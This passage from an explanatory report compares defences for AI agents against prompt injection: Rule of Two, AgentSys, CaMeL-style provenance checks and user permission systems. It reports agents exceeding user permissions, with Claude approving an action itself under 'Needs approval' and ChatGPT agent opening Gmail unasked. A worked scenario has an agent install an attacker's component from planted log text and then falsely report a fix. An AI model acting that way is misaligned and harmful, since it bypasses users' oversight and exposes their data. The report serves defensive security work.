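Map-reduce would suit an assistant that compares kettles. A separate model reads each product's reviews and returns scores for a few fixed categories, such as price and ease of use, and ordinary code then ranks the products. A review with injected instructions can improve its own kettle's scores, as a convincing fake review could, but it can't make the assistant ignore a rival. However, somebody has to choose the categories beforehand, and a defect that fits none of them may go unmentioned.

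Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications and describe what each design would make harder, but they did not build or measure the designs. They also note that two commands that seem harmless can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can only find and move files could still move a private file to a public folder.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta offers a simpler rule for deciding what an agent may do without supervision. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

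- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should get a person's approval for its actions, or pass some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that reads any website and fills in forms. It can do both safely if its browser holds none of the user's logins and it has little private information beyond the request. A programming agent with access to a company's live systems could instead read only material from approved authors.

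An agent's combination of capabilities can also change during a session. For instance, it could gather information from the web, then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems that hold private data. The connection has to be cut first because any text planted in a web page would still be in the agent's context when it opened the private data. The agent could then no longer be tricked into sending the data out, but the planted text could still mislead it about what the data means.

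The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but Meta has published no measurements of how many attacks it prevents or how many tasks it rules out. The rule's categories are also broad. "Changing something" covers both saving a draft and deleting a database, so a developer still has to judge how much harm each permission could do.

### AgentSys and short-lived readers

An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in its context, so a planted instruction gets another chance at every step. In Wen and colleagues' tests of tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived with the first tool result and 15.4% when it arrived with the second. Their defence, AgentSys, tries to keep such text out of the main agent's context without fixing the whole plan in advance:

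1. Before calling a tool, the main agent specifies the information it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and fills in those fields. The main agent receives only this structured answer, and AgentSys discards the worker's context.
3. If the worker needs to use a tool that could change something, another model checks the call first. This checker receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but no text from outside.
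4. If the checker objects, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output and lets the worker try again, up to a limit.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main agent can read each answer before deciding what to do next. Wen and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Progent checks each tool call against a set of permissions, and DRIFT plans tool calls in advance but can approve additions.

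| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |

The agent completed no fewer tasks with AgentSys than with no defence, apparently because the model worked better with a shorter context, but it used about four times as many tokens. Wen and colleagues compared their own system, AgentSys, with other defences on a weak model, which put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Separating the contexts, without the checker or the clean-up, reduced attack success to 2.2%, but the agent then completed only 56.1% of its tasks.

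Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets some untrusted text reach the model that makes decisions. For example, a field meant for a person's name can hold a sentence. AgentSys also doesn't check the main agent's own tool calls. When another language model repeatedly revised the attacks, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. AgentSys therefore makes attacks rarer with moderate drawbacks, while CaMeL has greater drawbacks but excludes certain attacks altogether.

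### One log entry in three designs

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps failing because the server has run out of memory, and an engineer asks an assistant to explain the latest log entry and fix the fault. An attacker has typed text into the checkout's address field, and the server has copied it into that entry. The text resembles a support note that blames a missing component and recommends installing it from a source the attacker controls.

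The engineer's request is risky because the assistant's choice of action depends on what it finds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often on such requests than on requests that name the action. It also found that some defences that restrict an agent's actions remained effective against attackers who adapted.

In an unrestricted design, the assistant can run any command that the engineer could. The model reads the entry and installs the recommended component. The attacker's code can now read customer records and passwords, and perhaps reach other servers. The assistant reports to the engineer that it has found and fixed the problem.

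In a read-only design, the assistant can read the logs and the server's measurements but can't run commands, so it can't install the component. It may still repeat the false diagnosis, and an engineer who believes it may install the component by hand, with the same result as before. An engineer who looks at the memory measurements will probably notice that the explanation doesn't fit, but will have lost some time while customers couldn't pay. If the assistant can also read stored passwords and open any web address, planted text could make it leak the passwords, so a read-only design should exclude both abilities. The drawback is that the engineer has to do every repair.

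A provenance-checked design could work much like CaMeL. The planning model receives the engineer's request and the company's list of approved repairs, but not the log entry. It writes a program that fetches the entry and the measurements, uses a model without tools to choose the cause from a fixed list, and runs the approved repair for that cause. If no cause fits, the program refers the fault to the engineer. A policy blocks the installation of any component whose name or source comes from the log.

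The planted text can still mislead the second model into choosing "missing component". The program then reinstalls the company's own approved version, so the attacker's component never reaches the server. Reinstalling the approved version is harmless but doesn't fix the checkout, and the wrong diagnosis prolongs the outage. Somebody who can cause errors at will might also trigger repeated pointless repairs, which a limit on automatic repairs would contain. Removing visitors' text from the telemetry, as Pasquini and colleagues propose, would also help.

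This third design handles only faults that someone has anticipated. It also ignores good advice that appears in a log, which is a real loss for a repair agent. A company with a few common, well-understood faults would lose little, but one whose systems fail in new ways every week might still rely on the engineer for most repairs.

### What human approval catches

Any of these designs could require the engineer's approval before an action. Approval works well when a person can easily see that an action is wrong. Someone who asked for a summary and then sees a request to pay a stranger $5,000 will probably refuse. A person can also allow an unusual but legitimate action that a fixed rule would block, such as a first payment to a new supplier.

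Other actions are hard for users to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a file-organising assistant might ask its user to approve many commands that only a computer expert would understand. An attacker could make a harmful one look ordinary. An attacker can also hide stolen data in an email, using characters that the screen doesn't display. Checking a draft takes little effort on a desktop computer but is much harder when a smartwatch reads it aloud.

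*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research on approval fatigue, in which frequent requests can lead people to grant more access than they should. Standing rules reduce the number of requests, but a rule that suits one situation can be wrong in another. A user who lets an assistant email a colleague about lunch hasn't necessarily agreed to let it send that colleague a salary list. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an earlier test with simulated users, in which rules that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

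Products could instead ask users to confirm only actions that would do serious harm and whose details came from outside sources, as Motwani's simulated office assistant did for payments based on saved memories.

### Permission systems in research and in products

Michael and Roesner, of the University of Washington, surveyed 21 proposals that let individual users set an agent's permissions, for a workshop in December 2026. CaMeL's policies, by contrast, are the same for every user.

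The proposals had three main aims. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting people write them in ordinary language. Eleven gave permissions a precise, formal definition. Twelve enforced permissions with ordinary code or a person's decision, so that a misled language model could not grant an exception. No proposal fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and nobody had formally verified the code that enforced the rules.

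The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

| Agent | How it handled permissions | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Settings to allow, block or require approval | It sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Requests for access, for example to read or delete files in a folder | They found no way within the app to withdraw access from an old session |
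| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval for every action that needs a permission | Users couldn't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions that users could set for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approval by default, with an optional AI reviewer | Users had to turn the reviewer on for all tools or none |

In Claude's case, the action was creating an email draft, which does little harm. But a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably have expected to be asked first, and could prevent such exceptions only by blocking the tool. Claude Code has a mode in which a model, instead of the user, reviews every action, and another that skips permission checks.

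These walkthroughs show what the products did in a few sessions, and the companies may have changed the products since. Michael and Roesner did not measure how many attacks the prompts stopped. Janus, a framework listed among the projects in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, may provide evidence on that. Its developers have used it to compare six designs for software that helps users decide on permissions.

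Companies document several other limits on their products. For example, Gemini blocks outside images, Copilot relies on the user to send an email, and ChatGPT checks the addresses an agent opens. Google's design for Chrome comes closest to CaMeL's separation of plan and data, because it keeps web pages away from the components that choose relevant sites and review actions, but it doesn't label each value as CaMeL does. The five agents that Michael and Roesner tried are closed-source, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them tracks provenance internally.
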